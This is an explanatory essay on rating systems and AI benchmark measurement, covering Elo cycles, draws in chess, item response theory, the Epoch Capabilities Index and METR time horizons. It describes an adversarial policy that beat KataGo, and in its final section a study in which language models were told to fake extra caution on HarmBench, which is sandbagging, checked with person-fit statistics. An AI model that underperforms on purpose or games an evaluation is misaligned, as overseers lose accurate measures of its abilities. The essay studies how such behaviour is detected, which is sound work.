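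Ratings can rank players in the wrong order even without cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, constructed a case with three players in which the first narrowly beats both of the others, while the second beats the third by a wide margin. Suppose each pair plays 100 games, and the first player wins 55 against each opponent while the second wins 95 against the third. The first has 110 wins and the second has 140, so the second gets the higher rating, even though it loses most of its games against the first.

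### How an amateur's victim beat a superhuman Go program

In 2022 a cycle appeared at the top level of Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Part of the evidence that KataGo was superhuman came from a chain of comparisons, in which an early version had beaten another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

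The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect that the ring was in danger until the adversary captured it. The adversary won over 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play well above human level, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the trick and used it unaided to beat several top programs.

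The adversary was otherwise a very weak Go player. Ordinary amateurs beat it, it beat KataGo, KataGo beat professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. The adversary's 97% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. A rating list containing only the adversary's games would therefore place those amateurs more than 600 points above KataGo, a superhuman program, even though every result was genuine.

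KataGo's developer began to train it on positions with such rings in December 2022, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which the attacker and the defender took turns to train against each other. Each defence stopped the attacks it had been trained on, but new attackers got through:

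| Defence | New attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | the last attacker from the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

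The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 64 steps. The new attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defender. The other defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that too. The defences helped somewhat, since attackers had a harder time when KataGo searched more, but they did not remove a weakness that a human novice can learn to avoid in a short lesson.

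### Repairs

One repair is to give each player two numbers, u and v, instead of one. In the version that Bertrand and colleagues studied, the logarithm of A's odds against B is

u_A v_B − v_A u_B

If every player's v is 1, the expression is the ordinary difference between two ratings. But it can also describe a cycle. If Rock, Paper and Scissors are equally spaced around a circle with a radius of √5, with u and v as their coordinates, the expression equals 4.33 for each winner. That gives a 99% chance of victory, close to the true 100%. Bertrand and colleagues proved that any table of results can be split into a sum of such patterns, of which at most one puts the players in a consistent order. On real data, including chess and the video game StarCraft II, their method predicted new pairings better than Elo ratings did. However, two numbers per player no longer amount to a ranking, and if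 the strongest pattern is a cycle, there is no best player.

Other methods produce a ranking but no forecasts. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) uses voting theory, treating each task as a ballot that ranks the competing systems by performance. Some voting rules are immune to clones, meaning that adding a copy of one candidate cannot change how the others rank. But a ballot doesn't record the size of the gaps between systems, so the resulting ranking can't show how far apart they are.

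Nash averaging, a method from 2018, takes the size of each win into account. It scores each competitor against the field, weighting opponents by an optimal mixed strategy for the game. In the two-Rock example, Paper and Scissors each get a weight of one third, and the two Rocks share the remaining third. Every player then scores half, as before the second Rock was added.

This works only for two-player contests in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extended it to any number of players and any pay-offs, so that they could treat a leaderboard of language models as a game in which two players choose models and a third chooses prompts. Their method looks for a joint plan from which no player would gain by switching to one fixed choice, and rates each choice by how little a player would lose by switching to it. If several plans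 qualify, it uses the most stable one, which makes the ratings unique. Someone who floods the leaderboard with copies of a prompt that suits their model gains nothing. But if a million people really do ask nearly the same question, a rating that ignores repetition is less informative about how well a model serves them.

None of this would matter much if cycles were rare, and there is a good case that they are. Bertrand and colleagues describe chess and Go as mostly transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, A nearly always beats C. An influential 2020 paper by Wojciech Czarnecki and others argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which would make the top of a rating list its most reliable part. Don-Yehiya and colleagues rely on a similar assumption for AI judges. These judges do produce cycles on single prompts, but the researchers expect most of them to average out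 over hundreds of prompts.

This seems right for players who normally meet, and the order on a well-connected list of chess programs is probably sound. But transitivity among those players is no evidence about a player who has never joined the pool. KataGo's ratings before 2022 forecast its games against professionals and other programs well. A better formula could not have found the weakness in those results, because nobody in those games was aiming for the ring. Finding it took a deliberate search for an opponent that could win, which used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

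## Ceilings from draws, perfect play and one-sided results

A contest has a ceiling if, above some level, more ability no longer changes the results. This can happen even without a judge, under rules that anyone can apply. The stronger player may already win every game, or nearly all games may end in draws.

### Five wins out of five

Suppose A beats B five times in a row. If A's chance of winning a game is p, the probability of this record is p⁵, which is highest when p is 1. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) uses this example to show that the best-fitting gap between the two players is infinite. An infinite gap implies that A is certain to win the sixth game, which is absurd because B might well win it.

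To publish a finite number, the analyst has to add something that did not come from the games. One method that Glickman describes gives each player a small number δ of imaginary wins against the other. The analyst can choose δ by deciding how likely A should be to win again after a single victory. After five wins, the odds in A's favour are (5 + δ)/δ:

| A's assumed chance of winning again after one win | δ | Odds after five wins | A's lead |
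|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1/98 | 491 to 1 | 1,076 |
| 90% | 1/8 | 41 to 1 | 645 |
| 75% | 1/2 | 11 to 1 | 417 |
| 67% | 1 | 6 to 1 | 311 |

All four leads come from the same five games. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) uses another method, which gives each player one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. A and B then have strengths of 3 and 1/3, so the odds are 9 to 1 in A's favor and A leads by 382 points. Statisticians call such an assumption a prior because it describes the players before any results come in. FIDE instead caps the lead, and its table converts a perfect score into a lead of 800 points.

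A longer winning streak pushes the number up even if A's ability stays the same. With δ at 1/2, A leads by 417 points after 5 straight wins, 802 after 50 and 1,200 after 500, so as long as A keeps winning, the rating mostly reflects how many games they have played. The results do support a lower limit. Five wins show with 95% confidence that A wins at least 55% of the time, which is a lead of 34 points, and 100 wins raise that limit to 607. They give no upper limit at all. (A perfect score on a written test causes the same difficulty.)

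### When almost every game is a draw

Draws, by contrast, pull ratings closer together. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world chess champion, wrote that proper play by both sides ought to end in a draw, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). In the 1886 match that made him champion, 75% of the games had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches.

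Under controlled conditions, programs also draw more often as they get stronger. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had Stockfish play itself at three strength settings. The share of draws was 1.1% at the weakest setting, 12.8% at the middle one and 16.2% at the strongest.

Correspondence chess, in which players may take weeks over a move and can usually consult programs, has moved much further towards draws. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Draws made up 75% of the games in the 25th final and 93% in the 30th, according to figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league. The 33rd final ended in August 2025 after almost three years. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*,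 counts 126 draws and 10 wins, all ten resulting from the death of one player, Dronov. The ten players credited with those wins share the title. The other six drew all their games, including the one against Dronov.

Suppose two players draw 95% of their games and the stronger one wins the rest. In 100 games, the stronger player gets 47.5 points from draws and 5 from wins, for a score of 52.5%. Under Elo's system, a player rated 17 points higher has an expected score of 52.5%, so the rating gap stops growing at 17 points even though the weaker player never wins. The maximum lead is 191 rating points if half the games are draws, 70 if 80% are, and 3 or 4 if 99% are.

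The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) ran into this limit, and in 2021 it asked Glickman for a new rating system. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) reports that about 95% of games between the ICCF's top players were draws and that their ratings had stagnated. In the paper's analysis of 149,731 games from 2016 to 2022 between players rated 50 points apart, the odds of a draw rose steadily with the players' average rating and levelled off slightly at the very top. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) reports the same pattern in 19,453 ordinary tournament games.

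His model adds a draw to the Bradley–Terry formula as a third possible outcome. A win for A has weight γ_A, a win for B has weight γ_B, and a draw has weight

ν × (γ_A γ_B)^((1+β)/2)

The chance of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. The constant ν sets how common draws are in general, and β sets how quickly they increase with strength. If β is zero, this is the model Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, in which two equal players draw equally often whether they are beginners or champions. The value of β that best fitted the ICCF's games was 0.57. At that value, if both players become 400 points stronger, each player's strength grows tenfold, but the weight of a draw grows 37-fold. With the best-fitting values of ν and β, two players rated 1500 draw 42% of their games and two rated 2500 draw 95%.

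Under this model, a draw between two top players is the expected result and hardly changes their ratings. But draws are also evidence of strength, so the basic formula would raise both players' ratings if two equally rated players drew. The ICCF's version instead counts a draw as exactly half a win.

The ICCF did not adopt the best-fitting values either. Those values would have raised many players rated 2400 or higher above 3000, and officials doubted that members would accept such numbers. They also gave too little weight to draws between top players, although the ICCF was changing the system because ratings had stagnated. The version in use since 2023 assumes that players draw 60% of the time at 1500 and 80% at 2500, and it lets ratings vary less from one quarter to the next. These settings keep the top ratings below 3000, so hundreds of points at the top of the list depend on what officials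 thought members would find credible.

The adopted version still forecasts well. In a test on 17,414 games, 5,149 had a winner, and the model's favourite won about 85% of those. But only 13% of games had a winner when White was among the strongest third of players, compared with 53% for the weakest third. A better model can make good use of the few wins among the strongest players, but telling those players apart requires more wins.

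### Counting to 21

A simple counting game shows what happens when the players have nothing left to learn. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who moves first can always win by adding 1 and then answering every addition of k with 5 − k. This brings the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21, whatever the opponent does.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave language models the rules of the game, had each write a program to play it, and ran the programs against one another. They used the models' ratings on a leaderboard based on people's votes as a rough measure of general ability. Skill at the game, plotted against that measure, follows a curve with two plateaus. The weakest models are all about equally bad. Above a certain general ability, ratings at the game rise until models find the winning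 strategy, and then the curve flattens again. Engels and colleagues call this second plateau task saturation. The curve fits the weaker models only loosely, which may be due to the leaderboard.

If two players both know the strategy, whoever starts wins. When they take turns to start, each scores 50%, even if one can also prove theorems and the other is a ten-line program. Their ratings are also equal against weaker players, because an expert who moves second takes over the winning sequence as soon as the opponent leaves it. An opponent who adds numbers at random must guess right five times in a row to stay on that sequence, which happens in one of every 1,024 games they start. The expert therefore scores 99.95% against the random player, a lead of 1,324 points, and a more intelligent player could not score higher.

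Results in a solved game can still distinguish between players who haven't learned the solution. In Connect Four, the first player can force a win, but only by starting in the centre column. When Flick and colleagues had a weak program play itself, starting there raised the first player's share of wins by 22.5 percentage points, but the first player was still far from certain to win.

Making such a game longer may not raise its ceiling. For example, the same strategy wins whether players count to 21 or to 1,001. A harder version helps only if it requires something the best players cannot yet do.

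### Ways to get more wins

Computer chess testers mostly deal with draws by starting from unbalanced openings, and they have each program play both sides to keep the match fair. A contributor to the Lichess forum discussion *ELO rating* described how this works in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which uses 50 openings twice each. If both games of a pair are drawn, the opening was probably a draw. If each program wins with the better side, the opening was probably winning for that side. If a pair ends 1½–½, one program made a mistake, either losing a drawn position or failing to win a won one.

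The best openings are those where the favoured side wins about half the time and draws the rest, because a small mistake in them often changes the result. Programs evaluate such positions at about +1.00. Another contributor wrote that even openings at +0.80 would produce almost only pairs of draws.

The lead in rating points then depends on which openings the organisers choose. Suppose program X wins 8 of the 50 pairs by 1½–½, program Y wins 2 by the same score, and the other 40 are level. X scores 53 out of 100 and leads by 21 rating points. If the organisers replace half of the openings, chosen at random, with ones that always give two draws, X can expect to score about 51.5 and lead by 10, although neither program has changed. Each lead also describes skill in positions that good players normally try to avoid, so it is not a forecast for games from the usual starting position.

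Another remedy is to count only games that somebody won. Glickman's model gives some support for this, because the weight of a draw cancels out in the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. Suppose A wins 4 games out of 100, B wins 1 and they draw 95. Under the usual calculation, A's score of 51.5% gives a lead of 10 points. Without the draws, A has odds of 4 to 1 and a lead of 241. Both numbers are correct, but the second applies only to games that somebody wins, and it would be the same whether those were one game in twenty or one in ten thousand.

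Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, suggested leaving out draws on a computer chess forum, and another tester, Ed Schröder, replied with a complete list. Stockfish 13 was first at 4098, with 1,157 wins and 46 losses. Larry Kaufman noted that on this list a switch to neural networks had added about 350 points to his program Komodo, and that leaving out draws "sure makes progress seem more dramatic". He also warned that in long games from normal openings, too few wins and losses would remain. Stockfish 13's margin of error was 51 points, despite more than a thousand wins, because its rating depends so heavily on its few losses. If it had lost none, its rating would have been infinite, like A's after five wins out of five.

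A third approach changes what counts as a win. Under "Armageddon" rules, one side starts with an advantage and a draw counts as a win for the other, so every game has a winner. Kaufman proposed removing White's c-pawn and counting draws as wins for White, which he thought roughly fair. Blass objected that this "is not exactly chess" and that programmers might tune their programs to the rule.

The ICCF is trying something milder. Nickel (2025), *Not all draws are the same*, describes a 13-player, 78-game tournament that uses a graded score to break ties. According to readers' comments below the article, a win scores 5–0, an ordinary draw scores 2–2, and a draw with one side ahead in material scores 3–1 in that side's favour. One reader objected that the side with less material is sometimes winning, and expected players to avoid sacrifices. If so, the new score would partly measure how well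 players hold on to their pieces. Uski (2025), *ICCF tries to value draws*, is a forum thread in which players discuss an ICCF tournament with unbalanced openings. One participant was glad to be in an event where 99% of the games would not be draws.

### Has the game run out, or the test?

All these remedies assume that the players still differ in some way that the ordinary contest doesn't show. That would be a ceiling of the instrument, meaning the particular arrangement of openings, time limits, scoring and opponents. Counting to 21 has a ceiling of the task, because no arrangement could separate two players who know the strategy. A long run of level results looks the same in both cases. To find out which it is, somebody has to change the arrangement and see whether the differences return. (A judge who cannot see the difference between two answers also creates a ceiling of the instrument.)

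In computer chess, differences in strength reappear when games start from unbalanced openings, so Stockfish's developers can still measure progress. With balanced openings, according to the Lichess discussion, the top of a rating list is now "basically a coin toss". The best programs can therefore still improve at chess, but they may be close to the ceiling of the narrower task of not losing from the normal starting position.

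The finalists in correspondence chess draw all their games, and one contributor to that discussion concluded that they had reached perfect play. But they would also draw every game if they all made mistakes that none of the others could exploit. Most of them probably rely on similar programs, which makes shared blind spots more likely. KataGo's weakness to rings didn't show in its results against its usual opponents either.

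This also makes it hard to say what rating a perfect player would have. If such a player beat today's best program in 10% of games and drew the rest, it would score 55%, which is a lead of 35 points. If the program drew only half of the games, the lead would be 191 points. With draws excluded, the lead would be infinite in both cases, because the perfect player would have won every remaining game. Nobody has observed these games, so an estimate has to assume how often the program would draw, for instance by extrapolating from the rising share of draws among current programs. Extrapolating this way means assuming that a perfect opponent would find no kind of mistake that those programs all miss.

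An estimate also has to specify the openings and how the perfect player chooses between moves that are equally good in theory. If every move in a position leads to a draw against the best replies, a perfect player may choose any of them, including one that is easy for a weaker opponent to answer. A fallible program that sets traps could score better against weaker opponents, and might even have a higher rating than the perfect player in a pool full of them. Hex on small boards doesn't require an estimate, because MoHex plays perfectly there and researchers can play against it.

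## Item response theory and the limits of the question-setter

When two chess programs draw every game, the results don't show which is stronger. An examiner can give both programs harder problems to find out, but someone must write each problem and know its answer, which becomes hard when the test-takers are better than the examiner.

Item response theory (IRT) is the family of models that place test-takers' ability and items' difficulty on one scale. Rasch's formula is the simplest of them. The two-parameter model adds one number for each item:

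P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The new number, a, is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. Somebody whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty solves it 62% of the time if a is 0.5 and 88% of the time if a is 2. When a is 1 for every item, the formula reduces to Rasch's, and one unit equals 174 chess rating points.

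Real items vary widely in discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the item response model to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which test, for example, whether a language model refuses harmful requests. Within every benchmark, discrimination varied roughly tenfold between items.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

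Nobody has to rate the questions first. Suppose many people attempt two items with a = 1, and exactly 100 of them solve only one of the two. If 73 of those solved the first item and 27 the second, the odds are 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the second item is about one unit harder. The calculation doesn't use anybody's ability, because ability cancels out, just as the difficulty of the questions did in the comparison of Ann with Ben.

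When items differ in discrimination, abilities no longer cancel, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best fit the table of right and wrong answers. It can start with raw scores as rough estimates of ability, use them to estimate the items' difficulties and discriminations, use those to improve the ability estimates, and repeat until the estimates barely change.

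Estimating an item's discrimination takes many test-takers, and AI benchmarks usually have few. An item that happens to separate a small group perfectly gets an infinite discrimination estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into halves and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. On one benchmark, those items kept only 28% of that discrimination in the second half. Adding mild assumptions about which values are plausible raised the figure to 68%.

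Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that item response theory can also give two AI models with the same accuracy different ability estimates. Suppose a test has four items of difficulty 0, two with discrimination a = 2 and two with a = 0.5. X solves only the first two, and Y solves only the other two. Both score 50%, but the best estimate of ability is 0.86 for X and −0.86 for Y, because failing a sharply discriminating item is stronger evidence of low ability. Using the plain percentage also requires an assumption, that every item is equally informative.

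### Linking tests through shared questions

Suppose a school gives a basic test to one class and an advanced test to another, with ten items in common. An analyst fits each test separately and sets the average ability of each class to zero. The shared items have an average difficulty of 1.2 on the first scale and −0.8 on the second, because the second class finds them easier. Since the items are the same, the zero of the second scale must be 2.0 units above the zero of the first. A student with an ability of 0.5 on the advanced scale is therefore at 2.5 on the basic one, without having taken the basic test. If the shared difficulties are more spread out on one scale than on the other, the analyst must also rescale one of the scales to match.

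Errors accumulate across links, as they do in a ladder of chess programs. If each difficulty has a standard error of 0.1 in each class, the standard error is about 0.045 for a link based on ten items and 0.09 for a chain of four such links. A leaked question would also bias the link. If one of the ten items had leaked to the second class and looked a full unit easier there, the link would raise the ability estimate of every student in that class by 0.1, including those who had never seen the leaked question.

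### Where a test runs out

Each item contributes a²P(1 − P) to the information about a test-taker's ability. The contributions of separate items add up, and the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total. For 50 items with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the results are as follows:

- At ability 0, P is 0.5, each item contributes 0.25 and the total is 12.5. The standard error is 0.28, or 49 chess points.
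- At ability 4, P is 0.982, each item contributes 0.018 and the total is 0.88. The standard error is 1.06, or 185 chess points.

A test-taker at ability 4 also has a 40% chance of solving all 50 items, in which case the best-fitting ability is infinite, as it was for the player who won all five games.

Items that discriminate more sharply are better near their own difficulty and worse far above it:

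| Discrimination of the 50 items | Standard error at ability 0 | At ability 2 | At ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 3.9 |

An examiner who uses 50 items of difficulty 0 to measure ability 0 would need 708 such items to measure ability 4 with the same precision, if every item has a discrimination of 1. Fifty items of difficulty 4 would also be enough. They are much less work to administer, but somebody has to find questions that a test-taker at ability 4 gets wrong half the time and work out the correct answers.

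### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose that 5% of the stored answers are wrong. A flawless test-taker never gives any of those answers, and so scores 95%. On items of difficulty 0, the formula turns that score into an ability of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The same errors push everyone's estimate down, but they do the most damage at the top:

| True ability | Answers really correct | Score with 5% of keys wrong | Estimated ability |
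|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 93.3% | 2.63 |
| Flawless | 100% | 95% | 2.94 |

The estimates for a test-taker of ability 4 and a flawless one now differ by only 0.31, less than half the standard error of a 50-item test at that level. More questions of the same quality would make the flawless test-taker's estimate of 2.94 more precise but no more accurate. An analyst who knew the error rate could build an upper limit of 95% into the formula, but then the flawless test-taker would effectively have a perfect score and an infinite estimate. Someone who copied the answer key, including its mistakes, would still score 100% and rank first.

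Statistics can reveal some mistakes in an answer key. In a multiple-choice test, weak test-takers who guess will sometimes pick the option that the key wrongly lists as correct, while strong ones avoid it. An item that weak test-takers are marked correct on more often than strong ones should therefore be rechecked. When the answer is a formula or a long number, however, hardly anyone will match a wrong key by luck. The results then look the same as those for a correctly marked item that is too hard for everyone, so someone has to work through the problem again to tell the two apart.

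An expert audit of physics benchmarks, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), sorted apparent errors by AI models into three groups:

- In a model error, the problem and the stored solution are sound and the model's answer is wrong.
- In a grader error, the model's answer is right but the marking program rejects it, for instance because it is in an equivalent mathematical form.
- In a benchmark error, the stored solution is wrong or the problem is ambiguous, inconsistent or missing a necessary assumption.

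After regrading, the audit found that leading benchmarks were nearly saturated, with much less room for improvement than the original scores suggested. However, an audit of answers marked wrong can only raise a score, because it doesn't check wrong answers that match an incorrect answer key.

Suppose an AI model correctly answers 49 of 50 hard physics problems, but the answer key is wrong on three of those 49. If nobody notices, the model scores 92% instead of 98%. On items of equal difficulty, that lowers its estimated ability by 1.4 units, or about 250 chess rating points. When a score is this close to perfect, a few marking errors can change the ability estimate substantially.

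### Benchmarks as items

Models quickly approach the maximum score on a single benchmark, so researchers combine many benchmarks. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It uses the two-parameter formula but treats each benchmark as a single item, so P becomes the average score on that benchmark.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, fitted 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. These cover only a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, because nobody runs old models on the newest tests or new models on the oldest. Models that have taken several benchmarks make those benchmarks comparable, much as shared questions make two classes comparable. Epoch AI has since increased the number of benchmarks to 41.

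Benchmarks of the same difficulty can differ widely in their slopes. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

Multiplying all abilities and difficulties by two and halving the slopes would leave every predicted score unchanged, so an analyst has to choose the size of a point as well as where zero falls. Epoch AI does this by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model has a range of plausible values relative to those two. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. The calculation doesn't use release dates or amounts of computing power.

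The original version used one number per model and predicted scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Its largest errors follow a pattern, with several Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, and some Gemini models doing the opposite.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption of a single ability more directly by comparing six possible structures on the answers of more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. The structure with one general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark predicted held-out answers best, with an average error of 0.21. The structure with only a general ability did nearly as well, with an average error of 0.23.

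They also found that some items stay correlated after the model has accounted for ability. Such items partly repeat one another, so standard errors that treat them as independent are too small. In the extreme case where 50 items are 25 pairs of duplicates, the standard error at ability 0 is 0.40 instead of 0.28.

A single number summarizes safety much less well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the differences between models across their eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a model can raise its average safety score by refusing nearly everything.

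A high place on the index also doesn't guarantee good work outside benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

People now use the index to support larger claims. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. He reports that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's progress on the index has roughly doubled.

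A claim about the speed of progress requires the models to be in the right order and a point near the top of the scale to represent as much improvement as a point lower down, but the two ends rest on different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested their method of detecting accelerations on simulated histories. It usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the histories that had none. METR did not rely on the index alone, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

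Anthropic also has an internal version of the index, with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, scores on the two versions are not comparable because too few results link the private benchmarks to the public ones.

### Working time as a measure of difficulty

An index of 150 has no meaning by itself. METR's time horizons give the scale a unit that anyone can understand, by using the time a skilled person needs for a task as the task's difficulty. If t is that time, the chance that an AI model succeeds is

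P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

This is the two-parameter model with ln h as the ability, ln t as the difficulty and β as the discrimination, except that each AI model has its own β. Here h is the AI model's 50% time horizon and t is the length of the task. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the AI model succeeds on half of the 4-hour tasks and 80% of the 1-hour tasks.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

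The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these human times. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so, as with chess programs, the differences are more reliable than the absolute level.

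Nguyen and Fithian also checked whether working time measures difficulty for AI. They estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models and compared it with the time humans took. The two agreed well overall, but difficulty for the models barely rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

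Repeated attempts also add less evidence than they seem to. If METR's simple curve were right and attempts were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time, but in the data they did 83% of the time. A model with a 2-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on each 2-hour task. METR found that, of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

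METR's scale stops being reliable at the long end. Its January 2026 release had 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or more. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice on its chart that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. The update adds tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

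Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but people have to complete them to supply the times. Each attempt at a month-long task requires a month of a professional's work, and some attempts fail. Nguyen and Fithian add that longer tasks need not continue the straight line, because the curve could flatten again anywhere beyond the present range.

### Difficulty for whom?

An item's difficulty is always relative to the population of test-takers. The analyst's choice of population matters because people and AI models differ sharply in which items they find hard. In a January 2026 note, METR reported that time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, while those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 2 minutes.

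Suppose a test contains 25 algebra items and 25 pictures of overlapping circles to count. For people, the circles would be easy and the algebra hard, but the reverse could be true for language models with poor vision. Fitting both groups together would put all 50 items near the middle of the difficulty scale, and a model that solved all the algebra and none of the pictures would get an average ability estimate. That estimate would poorly predict its results on either kind of item. If a system is far above people in some fields and below them in others, no single number can describe how far above human it is, and each field needs its own scale.

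Nobody can estimate an item's difficulty from results until somebody has solved it. If 20 test-takers at ability 0 all fail an item with a = 1, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that its difficulty is above 1.8, but every higher value fits better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all their models did equally well or badly, because those items contain no information about differences between the models. Ho and colleagues kept the newest benchmarks, on which few models did well, and think their method overestimated how difficult these were.

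An item that nobody solves may be just beyond today's systems or far beyond them, or its answer key may be wrong. The examiner can rule out a wrong key by building the item around an answer known in advance, but can't place the item on the difficulty scale until some systems solve it.

### Systems that hold back

The calculations so far have assumed that test-takers try to do well. A correct answer normally shows that a system can solve the problem, provided it didn't guess, see the answer beforehand or exploit a flaw in the marking. (METR's reviewers check suspicious successes for such exploits.) A wrong answer may mean that the system could not solve the problem or that it chose not to. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, so a system that fails deliberately, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging, gets a low ability estimate with a standard error as small as any other test-taker's.

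Person-fit statistics look for an unlikely pattern of answers behind an ordinary total. Suppose a test has five easy items of difficulty −2 and five hard ones of difficulty 2, all with a = 1. Anyone who solves five of the ten gets an ability estimate of 0. At that ability, the chance of success is 88% on each easy item and 12% on each hard one. The usual statistic, l_z, takes the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers, subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation:

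| Easy items solved | Hard items solved | Estimated ability | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −2.7 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | −8.6 |

The second pattern is suspicious, and the third is almost impossible for an honest test-taker at ability 0. But both could have innocent causes. For example, a language model with poor vision would fail easy items that contained pictures.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests where refusal counts as the right answer. They told language models that the models were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, so the deception made them look safer rather than less able. Some models were told to do this on every item, and others only in their weakest category or when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers set the detection threshold so that it would also flag 10% of the models that behaved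 normally.

| Extra caution | Flagged by l_z |
|---|---|
| Only in the weakest category | 90% |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 97% |
| On every item | 35% |

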